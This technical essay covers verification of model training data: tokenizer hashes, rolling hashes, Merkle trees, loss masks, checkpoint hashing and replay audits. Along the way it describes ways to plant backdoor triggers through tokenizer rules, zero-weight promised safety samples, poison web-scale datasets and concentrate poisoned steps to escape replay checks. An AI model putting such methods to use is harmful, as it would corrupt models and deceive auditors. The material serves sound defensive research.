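A tokenizer consists of a program and files that contain its vocabulary, the rules for joining characters into tokens, its special tokens and often rules for normalizing text. The launch measurement covers the program, but it covers the files only if they are part of the software image. Developers commonly keep the files on a disk with the data or download them instead.

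If someone swaps the token numbers for " not" and " now" in the vocabulary file before preprocessing, the raw text and the program don't change, but a model trained on the output will confuse the two words when its users run it with the correct file. Normalization rules allow more targeted changes, because they can replace one string with another. If a rare company name occurs in 250 documents, a single rule could replace it with a backdoor trigger in all of them. An inspector who opened those documents in the raw tree would see only the company name.

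Chantasantitam and colleagues include a hash of the tokenizer in their definition of training but not in their definition of preprocessing. The dataset may already consist of tokens when training starts, as BookCorpus did in their experiment, and the hash doesn't show that the same tokenizer produced them. Adding *h*(tokenizer) to the preprocessing quote would fill this gap, and the verifier could check that it matches the value in the training quote.

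The tokenizer hash should cover every tokenizer file and the version of the tokenizer library. It belongs in the batch log's transformation version field. The token encoding also needs a fixed rule, because the same tokens stored as 16-bit and 32-bit integers have different hashes, which could make an honest developer fail a check. A 16-bit integer can represent only 65,536 different tokens, so Reflection AI needs longer integers for Beam's vocabulary of about 152,000.

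### Finding a passage with a rolling hash

Packing makes it hard to search for a passage by its hash. A novel's opening sentence may start at any place in a sequence, and the hash of a sequence depends on everything in it. The window hashes in Liu and Sharma's log avoid this problem. For tokens *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, the hash of the window of *L* tokens that begins at place *r* is

*F*ᵣ = *d*ᵣ·*a*^(*L*−1) + *d*ᵣ₊₁·*a*^(*L*−2) + … + *d*ᵣ₊_L₋₁ (mod *p*),

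where *a* is a fixed base and *p* is a large prime. A list of *m* tokens has *m* − *L* + 1 windows.

For example, if *L* = 3, *a* = 10 and *p* = 97, the hash of the search passage 2, 7, 4 is the remainder of 274 divided by 97, which is 80.

- The sequence 5, 2, 7, 4, 9 has the window hashes 42, 80 and 70, so the passage is in the second window.
- The sequence 8, 8, 2, 7, 4 has the window hashes 9, 51 and 80, so the passage is in the third.

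After the first window, the program can calculate each remainder from the previous one. To move from the first window to the second in the sequence 5, 2, 7, 4, 9, it subtracts 5 · 100 from 42, multiplies the result by 10 and adds the new token, 4. This gives −4,576, which also leaves a remainder of 80 when divided by 97. The work per token is therefore the same however long the window is.

A match suggests but does not prove that the passage is in the corpus, because different windows can have the same hash. For example, the tokens 2, 6, 14 also give 274. Anyone who knows *a* and *p* can easily construct such collisions, and in a large corpus they also occur by chance. With four-byte hashes and 15 trillion windows, a passage absent from the corpus would still match about 3,500 windows. Eight-byte hashes would reduce the expected number to less than one millionth but double the size of the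 record. The verifier can settle doubtful cases by asking the developer to open the batch and checking it against the secure hash in the same log entry.

The absence of a match is stronger evidence, since identical tokens always have identical hashes, but it covers only exact copies of at least *L* tokens. With the 32-token window that Liu and Sharma use in a code example, a developer who changed one token in every 32 would leave no matching window. Splitting a passage between two sequences is less of a problem, because a passage of 63 tokens or more always has at least 32 on one side of the split.

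The fingerprint fails if the verifier uses the wrong tokenizer. Suppose another tokenizer turns the text that was tokenized as 2, 7, 4 into 31, 9. The first sequence might then begin 5, 31, 9, and the hash of that window is 43. A search for 80 finds nothing, although the text is there. A developer could exploit this by naming the wrong tokenizer to a publisher, who would then conclude that the model had never trained on its novel. So a claim that text is absent also needs the tokenizer's hash. Even with the right tokenizer, the first and last tokens of a passage can depend on the neighboring characters, so the publisher should search for windows from its middle.

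### Random crops from a seed

Augmentation gives the model slightly different versions of a sample. For example, a loader may cut a random 224 by 224 pixel square from a 256 by 256 pixel image and flip it half of the time. The square has 33 possible positions in each direction, so one leaf can produce 33 · 33 · 2 = 2,178 different inputs.

To make these choices repeatable, the loader can compute each of them from the run's seed *s*, the sample's index *i* and the epoch *e*:

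- Horizontal position: *H*(*s* ‖ *i* ‖ *e* ‖ "x") mod 33
- Vertical position: *H*(*s* ‖ *i* ‖ *e* ‖ "y") mod 33
- Flip: *H*(*s* ‖ *i* ‖ *e* ‖ "flip") mod 2

The verifier can then reproduce one image without processing the rest of the batch, and the crops don't have to be logged. If a sample can come up more than once in an epoch, the loader should count that sample's occurrences instead of epochs, since otherwise the copies would get the same crop. For methods that blend two images and their labels, the log has to contain both indices, and the share of each image can come from another hash.

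Most software instead draws random numbers from a generator whose state changes with every call, so the crop for one image depends on how many numbers the program has already drawn. This is easy to get wrong, as a widespread bug in PyTorch programs showed.

### The NumPy seed reports of 2021

In April 2021, Tanel Pärnamaa reported on Reddit that many PyTorch programs were applying identical augmentations to different images. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, publicized the problem on Twitter. *the quest for prng* (2021) recounts that Pärnamaa analyzed thousands of open-source projects with custom datasets and found the problem in the vast majority, including PyTorch's official tutorial and code from OpenAI and NVIDIA.

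The programs used NumPy, a numerical library, to choose their crops. Each worker process began as a copy of the main process, so all the workers inherited the same state of NumPy's random number generator and drew the same numbers. By default, PyTorch stopped the workers at the end of an epoch and created new copies from the same state, so the numbers repeated in the next epoch too. PyTorch's notes for version 1.9 show the effect with an example in which one worker loads samples 0 and 1, another loads samples 2 and 3, and each sample receives a random number below 10,000.

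| Sample | Version 1.8.1, first epoch | Version 1.8.1, second epoch | Version 1.9.0, first epoch | Version 1.9.0, second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 340 | 340 | 8,715 | 1,374 |
| 1 | 7,512 | 7,512 | 5,555 | 996 |
| 2 | 340 | 340 | 6,379 | 143 |
| 3 | 7,512 | 7,512 | 1,432 | 3,507 |

*the quest for prng* argues that this was not a bug, because PyTorch's documentation warned about it and explained how to seed the workers. That is a fair defense of the library, but it hardly matters to a verifier, who has to know what the program did. A log with the correct indices, seed and code version would have looked normal, and only someone who examined the finished batches would have noticed that the crops repeated.

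PyTorch 1.9 gives each worker its own NumPy seed, so workers no longer repeat each other's random numbers. However, the numbers used for a sample still depend on which worker loads it. If a run resumes with four workers instead of two, the random crops change even though the seed and sample order stay the same. PyTorch's recommended code for reproducible loading has the same limitation because it seeds NumPy and Python's own generator once per worker. Computing each random choice from the sample's index avoids the problem.

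Using one seed for several libraries can cause another kind of repetition. According to PyTorch's *[DataLoader] Add `generate_state` for NumPy seeding*, a follow-up change from 2021, NumPy's and Python's random generators use the same algorithm and would produce the same sequence from the same seed. A program that used one for the crop and the other for the flip would correlate two choices that should be independent. The labels "x", "y" and "flip" in the hashes above prevent this.

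### Library versions and GPU decoding

The table of random numbers also shows why the log must identify library versions. Both halves use the same test script and seed, but upgrading PyTorch changed every number. Hashing the random choices directly removes this dependence, but the transformations themselves can change too. A new version of an image library may round differently when it resizes a picture, and changing a single pixel by 1 changes the hash of the batch.

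Decoding images on a GPU makes exact repetition harder. The JPEG standard allows decoders some freedom in rounding, so a GPU and a CPU, or two kinds of GPU, may produce slightly different pixels from the same file. A verifier without the original hardware would then get a different batch hash even if the run was honest.

The simplest remedy is to decode and transform images on the CPU with fixed library versions, though this slows loading. If that is too slow, the loader can log a hash of the compressed files and crop positions, which any machine can reproduce, and a second hash of the finished batch, which the verifier checks on matching hardware. The developer can also keep a few finished batches for the verifier to compare pixel by pixel with its own version, accepting differences of one or two brightness levels. A malicious developer could hide small changes within that tolerance, but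 attesting the decoding program leaves less room for them.

### Samples that the loss ignores

A sample can pass every check, enter a batch and still teach the model nothing. Training code often multiplies the loss for each token by a mask and each sample's loss by a weight:

loss = (1/*M*) · Σ *w*ᵢ · *m*ᵢⱼ · ℓᵢⱼ

Here ℓᵢⱼ is the loss on token *j* of sample *i*, the mask *m*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the token counts and 0 otherwise, *w*ᵢ is the sample's weight, and *M* is the number of tokens that count. A sample contributes nothing to the gradient of this loss if its weight is 0 or its mask is 0 everywhere. A developer who had promised to train on 1,800 safety samples could load all of them, log their indices and set their weights to 0.

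Masks have many legitimate uses. When fine-tuning on conversations, developers commonly mask the user's messages so that the model learns to write only the replies. Reflection AI masks the first token of each new document in a packed sequence because the text before it belongs to a different document. In sequence 1 of the earlier example, this removes only the first tokens of B and C from the loss.

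A document excluded from the loss can still influence the model if it shares a sequence with other documents. If the loss mask covers all of document B but attention crosses document boundaries, the model uses B as context when it predicts a later document C. The gradient for C then depends on B, even though the model is never trained to predict B. A verifier needs both the loss mask and the attention mask to conclude that B had no effect.

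Weighting the loss can also have a similar effect to repeating data. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* treats sampling and reweighting as two ways to change how much a part of the dataset contributes to training. A developer who wants books to count five times as much can draw them five times as often or multiply their loss by five, but the log's indices show only the first method. A negative weight makes the model less likely to produce the text.

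Each token's weight in the loss also depends on how the code averages the loss. Suppose one sequence has 8,000 tokens that count toward the loss and another has 80. If the code averages within each sequence first and then across sequences, each counted token in the second has 100 times the weight of one in the first. A single average over all 8,080 tokens gives them equal weight.

The hash of the finished batch should therefore cover the masks, weights and position numbers as well as the tokens. In Megatron Core, the dataset code builds the masks and positions, according to NVIDIA's *core.datasets.gpt_dataset*, so the loader has them when it computes the hash. The averaging rule is part of the training code, so a verifier must also examine that code. Liu and Sharma include the loss calculation in the function they attest, so a replay of the step would repeat it.

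Storing every mask would take one bit per token, or 1.9 TB for the whole corpus. A more practical log stores the rule that generates the masks, along with each sequence's weight and number of unmasked tokens. These per-sequence entries take six bytes each, or 11 GB in total. A verifier can search the log for sequences with a count or weight of zero and open those first. When several documents share a sequence, the count can be above zero even if one document is fully masked, so the verifier also has to apply the rule to the pieces in the packing map.

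## Streaming and growing datasets

The checks described so far assume that the corpus is complete before training and that the loader can read it from disk. Large runs often stream their data instead. Sometimes the corpus is complete but sits in remote storage, and the loader downloads pieces of it during the run. This only makes checking more complicated. In other cases, some of the data does not exist yet when the run starts, which limits what the developer can claim.

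### A fixed corpus in remote storage

Developers usually split a large corpus into shards, which are files that each hold many samples. The hash tree can follow the same split. The samples in shard *j* have their own tree with root *S*ⱼ, and a second tree over all the shard roots gives the corpus root *R*.

Suppose each shard holds 16,384 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Each shard then takes up 537 MB, and the corpus of 15 trillion tokens fills about 112,000 of them. The list of shard roots is only 3.6 MB, so every machine in the cluster can keep it in protected memory, which would be hard with 59 GB of leaf hashes. Since 16,384 is a power of two, the shard roots are the nodes 14 levels above the leaves in a tree built by Laurie and colleagues' rule, and the published corpus root stays the same. If the shards hold different numbers of samples, the upper tree also has to cover each shard's sample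 count, which determines the shape of that shard's tree.

The loader checks the data as it arrives:

1. At the start of the run, load the list of shard roots, compute *R* from it and compare the result with the published root.
2. Download shard *j* into protected memory.
3. Hash its samples, build the shard's tree and compare its root with *S*ⱼ.
4. If they match, release the samples for training. Otherwise, discard the shard and download it again.

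Hashing a shard takes about half a second on one core. Retrying is safe as long as the loader never skips a shard.

The loader needs this check even over an encrypted connection, which protects the data only in transit. A developer who controls the storage account can still replace a shard at the source. Many loaders also save downloaded shards on a local disk for the next epoch. The operator controls that disk, so the loader has to check the samples again whenever it reads them. To do this, it can keep the shard's leaf hashes in memory, which takes about 0.5 MB per shard. To check a single sample fetched from remote storage, the loader needs only 14 sibling hashes, or 448 bytes, because it already has the shard root.

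### Lists of web addresses

Some image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. A hash tree over such a list commits to the addresses but not to the images that the servers return.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. When a domain name's registration lapses, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1 percent of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. In a simulated attack, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a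 chosen image as intended in 60 percent of trials. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

Published hashes protect a dataset's images only if they cover the images and download programs check them. LAION-5B was released with hashes of the image URLs and captions, which did not protect the images. Two older face datasets had hashes of the images, but most download programs did not check them. The maintainers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of the images after Carlini and colleagues notified them.

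Web content also changes for harmless reasons, such as when a site resizes its images. The researchers compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A developer that had built a tree over the images in 2018 and kept only their addresses could have opened only a third of the leaves in 2023. Developers therefore have to download the data, build the tree over the bytes they received and keep a copy.

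### Adding samples to a published tree

A developer may also want to train on data that does not exist yet, such as next month's news or conversations with users. It can't commit to this data before the run, but it can extend the tree as data arrives and use the same kind of consistency proof as public logs to show that the older part hasn't changed.

Let *R*₄ be the root for the four news articles in the earlier example. Two more articles arrive, with leaf hashes *L*₄ and *L*₅. The developer computes

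*N*₄₅ = *H*(0x01 ‖ *L*₄ ‖ *L*₅)

*R*₆ = *H*(0x01 ‖ *R*₄ ‖ *N*₄₅)

and publishes *R*₆ with the new count. For a verifier who has kept *R*₄, the consistency proof is the single hash *N*₄₅. The verifier combines it with *R*₄ and compares the result with *R*₆. If the developer had meanwhile edited article 2, the left half of the new tree would no longer have the root *R*₄, and the comparison would fail.

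The proof is this short because four is a power of two, so the whole old tree becomes one half of the new one. When a seventh article arrives, the proof consists of *R*₄, *N*₄₅ and *L*₆, and the verifier has to rebuild both roots:

*R*₆ = *H*(0x01 ‖ *R*₄ ‖ *N*₄₅)

*R*₇ = *H*(0x01 ‖ *R*₄ ‖ *H*(0x01 ‖ *N*₄₅ ‖ *L*₆))

The first line shows that *R*₄ and *N*₄₅ make up the old tree, and the second shows that both are still in place in the new one. According to Laurie and colleagues, a proof needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes. For 1.83 billion samples, that is at most 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes.

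Existing samples keep their positions when the tree grows, so the indices in the batch log remain valid. A developer who has to delete a sample, perhaps at its author's request, can erase the text and the salt but must keep the leaf hash, and nobody can open the leaf afterward.

### Commitment before use

A consistency proof does not show when the new samples entered training. To establish that, the loader must not use a sample until the developer has published a root that covers it. Before switching to a new root, an attested loader can require a consistency proof from the current root and an inclusion proof that the new root is in a public log. It then writes the new root, the sample count and the public log's signature into the batch log. Nobody can predict that signature, so the hash chain shows that every later batch came after publication.

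Before training on new data, the loader should check that the data's root is in the log, not just that the log has promised to add it. In Certificate Transparency, a log first returns a signed promise to add an entry within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay. Laurie and colleagues calculate that someone could use a fraudulent certificate for up to twice this delay before outsiders can find it in the log. With a delay of 24 hours, a loader that accepted promises could train for two days on data whose root no outsider had seen.

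Until the developer publishes the next root, it can add, drop or replace samples undetected in the new part of the dataset, but not in the parts covered by earlier roots. Publishing more often leaves fewer samples open to change. If a corpus grows by 20 million samples a day, daily publication leaves up to 20 million samples open to change, and hourly publication leaves up to about 830,000.

However, if the loader uses each part as soon as it is published, a developer who publishes very often can use its knowledge of the current weights to design samples that push them in a chosen direction. The large run in the earlier calculations, spread over 90 days, takes about seven steps a minute, so a developer who publishes every minute can respond to weights that are only seven steps old. To prevent this, the developer can still publish every hour, but the loader holds each part back for a day.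 By the time the loader uses the samples, the weights they were designed for are some 10,000 steps old. Inspectors can open samples during that day.

Waiting before publishing can also make sense. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia would copy each article for its regular snapshots and vandalize the article just beforehand. Even if editors soon undid the change, the snapshot would still contain it, and a hash tree built over the snapshot would commit to it. The researchers estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring limits such as bans. They suggest holding a snapshot back and applying later corrections from trusted editors. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 percent.

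### Split views and witnesses

The rule assumes that everyone sees the same public log, but a dishonest log operator can show different versions to different people. Suppose the regulator and the loader see versions that share the first four entries but differ in the next two. Only the loader's version includes a root that covers pirated novels, yet each version has a valid consistency proof from the shared entries. Comparing the two logs' roots would expose this split view, but Laurie and colleagues do not define a way to do this.

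A common remedy is to have outside parties, called witnesses, check the log and add their own signatures to its root. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines such a signature as a statement that, at the given time, this was the root of the largest consistent tree the witness had seen for the log. The witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. Once it has signed the regulator's six-entry tree, it will refuse to sign the loader's, because two different trees of the same size can't be consistent.

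One witness is not enough, since the log operator could show each version to a different witness. A witness's signature means only that nobody has shown that witness a split view, according to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project. The loader should therefore require signatures from at least *N* of *M* listed witnesses. If two conflicting versions each have *N* signatures, at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses must have signed both. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 10, the operator would need at least five dishonest witnesses to get both versions accepted.

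The calculation works only if the loader and the verifiers use the same list of witnesses. According to another message on the Sigsum list, if two users trust entirely different witnesses, the log could show each user a different tree without anyone noticing. The loader's measured configuration should contain the witnesses' public keys, because otherwise the operator could supply its own keys.

Witnesses for public logs already exist, though the networks are young. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians are running 15 dedicated devices. A single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, so ten signatures from these devices are weaker evidence than ten from unrelated organizations. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a separately run witness that new logs can join through shared lists, but this witness is a test installation, and its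 operator warns of bugs. Witnesses also do not examine what a log contains, so they would sign one even if its roots committed to pirated novels.

### A new seed for each part

If data arrives during the run, the developer cannot compute a seed from the whole corpus before training starts. Choi and colleagues offer a variant for a developer who trains on datasets *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on in turn, finishing each before receiving the next. The developer computes a separate seed from each dataset, using the same formula as before.

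The method requires each dataset to be large enough that the developer can't get a particular order by trying different values of *s*_rand. Twelve samples have about 479 million possible orders, so at least one of the 4.3 billion values of *s*_rand almost certainly gives the order the developer wants. With 13 samples the chance is about 50 percent, and with 20 it is negligible.

Even with large parts, the developer can still gain the smaller advantage calculated earlier by searching for a seed that places about four chosen samples early. If it can vary *s*_rand or the data for each part, it gets one such search per part, or 90 over 90 daily parts. Public randomness prevents this if each part gets its own random number after publication, and the waiting period leaves time for that. The seed shuffles samples only within a part, so the developer still decides which data comes early in the run.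 Mixing each new part with samples from all earlier parts would weaken that control.

Choi and colleagues exclude both reinforcement learning and online learning, in which data keeps arriving as the model trains. Under the size condition, data can arrive in large parts but not as a continuous stream, because a part with one sample has only one possible order, regardless of the seed.

### From "before the run" to "before its use"

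The evidence can support a claim that the developer fixed a complete corpus before the run. Su and colleagues' protocol is a strict example, since it fixes even the learning rate for every step in advance. With a growing corpus, the developer can claim at most that it fixed each part before using it.

Let *p*(*i*) be the time the developer first published a root covering sample *i*, *u*(*i*) the time the loader first used that sample, and *t*₀ the time the run started.

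- Corpus fixed before the run: *p*(*i*) < *t*₀ for every sample used.
- Each part fixed before its use: *p*(*i*) < *u*(*i*) for every sample used.

Under the first condition, the developer chose all the data without having seen any weights from later in the run. Under the second, it can test the model after six parts and choose the seventh based on the results. That may be good practice, for instance if the tests show a gap in the model's medical knowledge, but it also lets a developer steer the model in ways nobody could have inspected at the start. The verifier also does not know in advance how large the corpus will become. Searches after the run work as before, because the last root covers every part.

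### Text that the model writes during training

In reinforcement learning on text, the model generates answers to prompts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers depend on the model's weights when it generates them, so the developer can record them but cannot commit to them in advance. Text generated by another model before the run can go into the Merkle tree like any other sample.

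The developer can still commit beforehand to the prompts, the scoring program and the settings for generating answers. The answers go into the batch log when training uses them. Liu and Sharma's record suits this purpose because it needs no corpus root. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a similar hash chain for reinforcement learning, with an entry for every interaction between the model and its environment and for every weight update. Replaying the interactions must reproduce the recorded values exactly. The paper cautions that a match does not establish that the logging program recorded training faithfully. Attestation of the logger would fill that gap.

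A log of answers does not prove that the stated model wrote them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) addresses this problem for reinforcement learning across many untrusted computers. The computers commit to their calculations as they generate text, and validators can check those commitments up to 100 times faster than the text was generated. Validators can save more time by checking a random selection of answers, because the selection is not revealed to the computers in advance.

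A developer can mislead even with genuine answers by selecting them by hand. For example, it could have the model write 16 answers to each prompt and train only on the four that favor a particular company. To expose this, the log must also include hashes of the 12 discarded answers, and the measured configuration must contain the rule for choosing among the 16.

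## From logged batches to the final weights

All of this evidence concerns data, but a developer releases a file of weights. The developer could train one model on the million licensed articles, with an enforced root and a complete batch log, and then delete that model. It could then train a second model on pirated novels without logging anything, and publish it with the first model's log. The inclusion proofs, chain values and quotes would all be genuine, but they would come from training the deleted model.

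A hash of the final weights in the last quote prevents this simple exchange. It doesn't show that the logged batches produced those weights, because the program could have loaded a finished model from disk just before requesting the quote. The verifier has to know that every update had the form

(*w*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁) = *f*(*w*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *B*ₜ),

where *w* stands for the weights, *o* for the optimizer's state, *B*ₜ for the logged batch and *f* for the declared update program. Unlogged data can influence the model if it gets into any of these inputs or into *f* itself.

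### Four routes around the log

| Route | Example | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The run begins with a model already trained on the novels | Weights computed from a public seed, or a hash that matches a model with its own record |
| Swapped checkpoint | After a restart, the program loads weights from another run | A hash of the weights and optimizer state, checked before loading |
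| Data in the training code | The program contains the novels as constants | A measurement of the program, which someone has to read |
| Direct path from storage to the GPU | A device writes data into GPU memory without using the loader | The GPU's attestation that confidential mode is on, and a measurement of the software that controls the GPU |

In the extreme case, as Choi and colleagues note, a developer could declare the finished weights to be the starting weights. Statistical tests of whether the starting weights look random are loose enough for an attacker to exploit. Computing the starting weights from the same seed as the sample order solves the problem, provided the developer cannot choose the seed. The optimizer's state should start at zero, since it can carry information too.

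Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so the verifier needs that model's record too. Without it, the developer can make claims only about the added training. Liu and Sharma support fine-tuning by giving the verifier the starting weights and assuming that inspection would reveal any large amount of information hidden in them. This assumption seems optimistic for a model with billions of weights.

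Measuring the training code makes changes to it detectable, but the verifier still has to examine what it contains. Liu and Sharma also limit the size of the update program, so it cannot contain a whole corpus, though it could still contain a small set of documents. At four bytes per token, the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would take up about 1.7 MB, and a novel of 130,000 tokens about 0.5 MB.

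Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that lets a network card exchange data with GPU memory without going through the processor. As a side effect, data from the network has to pass through the confidential virtual machine, where measured software handles it. A new standard, TDISP, is meant to let devices such as network cards join the protected environment and use the direct path again. A verifier would then also need to know which devices had joined and what they were allowed to send.

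### Running the whole step in attested hardware

The most direct remedy is to run the loader, the training code and the GPUs inside one attested environment. The weights stay in protected memory between steps, so the program needs to hash them only when it saves a checkpoint, because that file leaves the protected environment. The attestation quote made at each checkpoint ties this hash to the batch log.

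A checkpoint for a model with 70 billion weights might hold 12 bytes per weight, with four for a copy of the weight and eight for two optimizer values, or 840 GB in total. If 256 machines each hash their share on one core, hashing takes about 3.3 seconds. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the total is about 49 minutes over the 894,000 steps of the large run, even if training pauses each time.

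The released file usually differs from the last checkpoint. Developers drop the optimizer's state, convert the weights to a format with fewer bits, and sometimes average several checkpoints. Each of these steps changes the file's hash. The chain of evidence extends to the released file only if the conversion program also runs in a TEE and produces a quote with the hashes of its input and output, as attested preprocessing does for data.

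The 10 to 13 percent slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured on eight GPUs applies to training in the 16-bit format bf16. With the 8-bit format FP8, a step took 18.0 seconds in confidential mode and 14.5 seconds without it, a slowdown of 24 percent. The shorter format speeds up the arithmetic, so encrypted traffic between GPUs takes up a larger share of each step. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and assumed that the hardware is secure.

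The overhead for a cluster is less certain because the measurements did not include traffic between machines. Without the direct path, this traffic has to use the encrypted connection between GPU and processor, which carries about 10 GB per second for each GPU. If every machine exchanges the full gradient of the 70-billion-weight model, each sends about 280 GB per step, which takes at least 3.5 seconds with eight GPUs per machine. A run of 894,000 steps over 90 days has 8.7 seconds per step, so the exchange would slow training considerably unless the program could overlap it with computation or divide the model so that less data crosses between machines.

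### Memorization tests

In 2023, Choi and colleagues tried to avoid special hardware altogether. In their scheme, the developer gives the verifier the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows traces of the data that supposedly came just before it. For a sample *d* and a checkpoint with weights *W*, they define a memorization score:

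*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

The score is the held-out loss minus the loss on the sample, so losses of 3.2 and 3.0 give a score of 0.2. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights was trained for 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. On average, the score for each segment of data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on that segment, then slowly declined. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. Testing 1 percent of the samples took about 1.3 percent of the computation used for training.

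This test exposed several kinds of falsified training history. When the researchers joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. When they fabricated checkpoints by averaging two real ones, the expected peaks were missing. The test could also indicate that a developer had skipped as little as 5 percent of a segment.

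However, this test could not detect added data, because a verifier cannot calculate a score for text it does not have. A developer who trained on all the licensed articles and the novels would pass. Choi and colleagues proposed retraining suspicious segments and comparing the result with the reported checkpoint, relative to how far the weights had moved. Retraining exposed a segment to which they had added 5 percent GitHub code. The verifier could choose segments to retrain by looking for unusually large weight changes or by picking at random. The researchers conceded that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and that their method could not yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.

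Two later comparisons confirmed the weakness that Choi and colleagues had acknowledged in the memorization test, although each research group was comparing the test with its own system. Liu and Sharma found that the test did not reliably detect inserted sequences, whereas their system did. Su and colleagues let an attacker push the language model Qwen3-4B toward chosen wrong answers as hard as each verification method allowed. The attack succeeded on 86 percent of targets under the memorization test, the same rate as with no check.

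### Signed records and random replay

Replay can detect added data without the verifier having to know what was added. If the declared program, starting from the recorded state, does not turn the recorded batch into the recorded result, something else influenced the step. Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, applies this idea to individual updates:

1. Before an update, it records a sketch (a short summary) of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state, and hashes of the batch, including the rolling window hashes described earlier.
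2. After the update, it records the new sketch and the new state's hash.
3. A hash of the record so far and the verifier's random number decides whether to check this update. The probability is 1 percent.
4. For a selected update, it restores the earlier state, repeats the calculation, and compares the sketch, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record and adds it to the hash chain.

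The trainer must commit to the result before learning whether the system will check it. All of this happens on the trainer's machine, so the verifier only has to check the record, which needs no GPU. Each step's initial sketch and state hash must also match those from the end of the previous step, which prevents checkpoint swaps.

To make the sketch, the system multiplies each weight matrix *θ* by a fixed, much narrower matrix *Q* and hashes the product. Suppose a row of *θ* has four weights and *Q* is a single column whose entries are all 0.5. The product is half the sum of the weights. Changing only one weight always changes the product, but raising one by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1 leaves it the same. If *Q* has *l* columns, a change must affect at least *l* + 1 weights in a row to leave that row's product unchanged. Anyone with the released weights can repeat the calculation and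 look for the result in the record.

*Q* is public, so an attacker can search for changes that the sketch doesn't detect. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million weights, using an optimizer to alter the model's behavior on chosen text while leaving the sketch almost unchanged. The sketch still detected every altered model they report. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and one method of attack.

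If the system replays each step with probability *p* and catches every false step it replays, the probability that *k* false steps all go undetected is (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| False steps | Chance that all escape, 1% replayed | Chance that all escape, 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 5% | practically zero |

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of added or replaced data in every amount that earlier research had found effective for poisoning, but they spread the false data evenly over the run. An attacker who puts one poisoned document into each of 250 steps has an 8 percent chance of escaping detection, and putting all 250 documents into ten steps raises that chance to 90 percent. To detect an attack confined to ten steps with 95 percent confidence, the system would have to replay about 26 percent of the run. Souly and colleagues'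 language-switching experiments suggest that concentrating the documents may make the poisoning less effective, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

The percentages also depend on assumptions that Liu and Sharma do not prove. Their worst-case bound allows for an update that changes only a few weights, chosen so that the sketch stays the same. A replay could then detect the change only by comparing a single random weight, which is very unlikely to be one of the changed weights in a model with billions of them. Training on undeclared text would normally change far more weights, as well as the optimizer's state, which a replay compares in full. The table is therefore a reasonable estimate for hidden training data but not for deliberate edits to the weights.

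The slowdown mentioned earlier, to at most 1.19 times the normal running time, was measured on a model with 2.02 billion weights using two GPUs. Frontier training uses thousands of GPUs, so it is hard to judge from this result how much the system would slow a frontier run.

The greater weakness is the obfuscated program that holds the signing keys. The formal proof assumes a cryptographically secure way of attesting the recording software, but the system uses the obfuscated program instead because it is faster. Liu and Sharma had an AI agent, Kimi K3, spend eight hours trying to reverse-engineer the system and produce a false record that would pass, but it failed. They describe this as a minimal exercise, not a professional audit. A developer with a valuable model to hide could spend months on the same problem, so the signing program should run in a TEE for high-stakes claims.

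### Replay on someone else's GPU

An outside verifier who repeats a step on different hardware will usually get slightly different weights, even if the developer was honest. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 101. GPUs add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the chip model and the software, and small differences can grow over many steps. The verifier therefore has to accept differences up to some limit, and an attacker can make changes that stay within it.

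Su and colleagues' system, OVIG, is for a company that hires an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The task fixes every batch in advance, and the provider saves a checkpoint every *s* steps. After training, the provider publishes the root of a hash tree over the checkpoints in order. The first checkpoint must match the starting model, and the last must match the returned model. A public random number, drawn only after these steps, determines which intervals between checkpoints a committee will repeat. Neighboring intervals share a checkpoint, so the provider cannot join parts of different runs without creating a false interval.

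For each selected interval, the committee trains from the first checkpoint to the second. It then computes the gradient on the same batch at both its own endpoint and the one the provider reported. Su and colleagues compare gradients because clipping and scaling can hide a deviation in the weights. They compare the whole distribution of differences because a single average could hide a large change in a few places. To set the permitted differences, they repeated honest training on ten kinds of GPU, then tripled the resulting limits as a safety margin.

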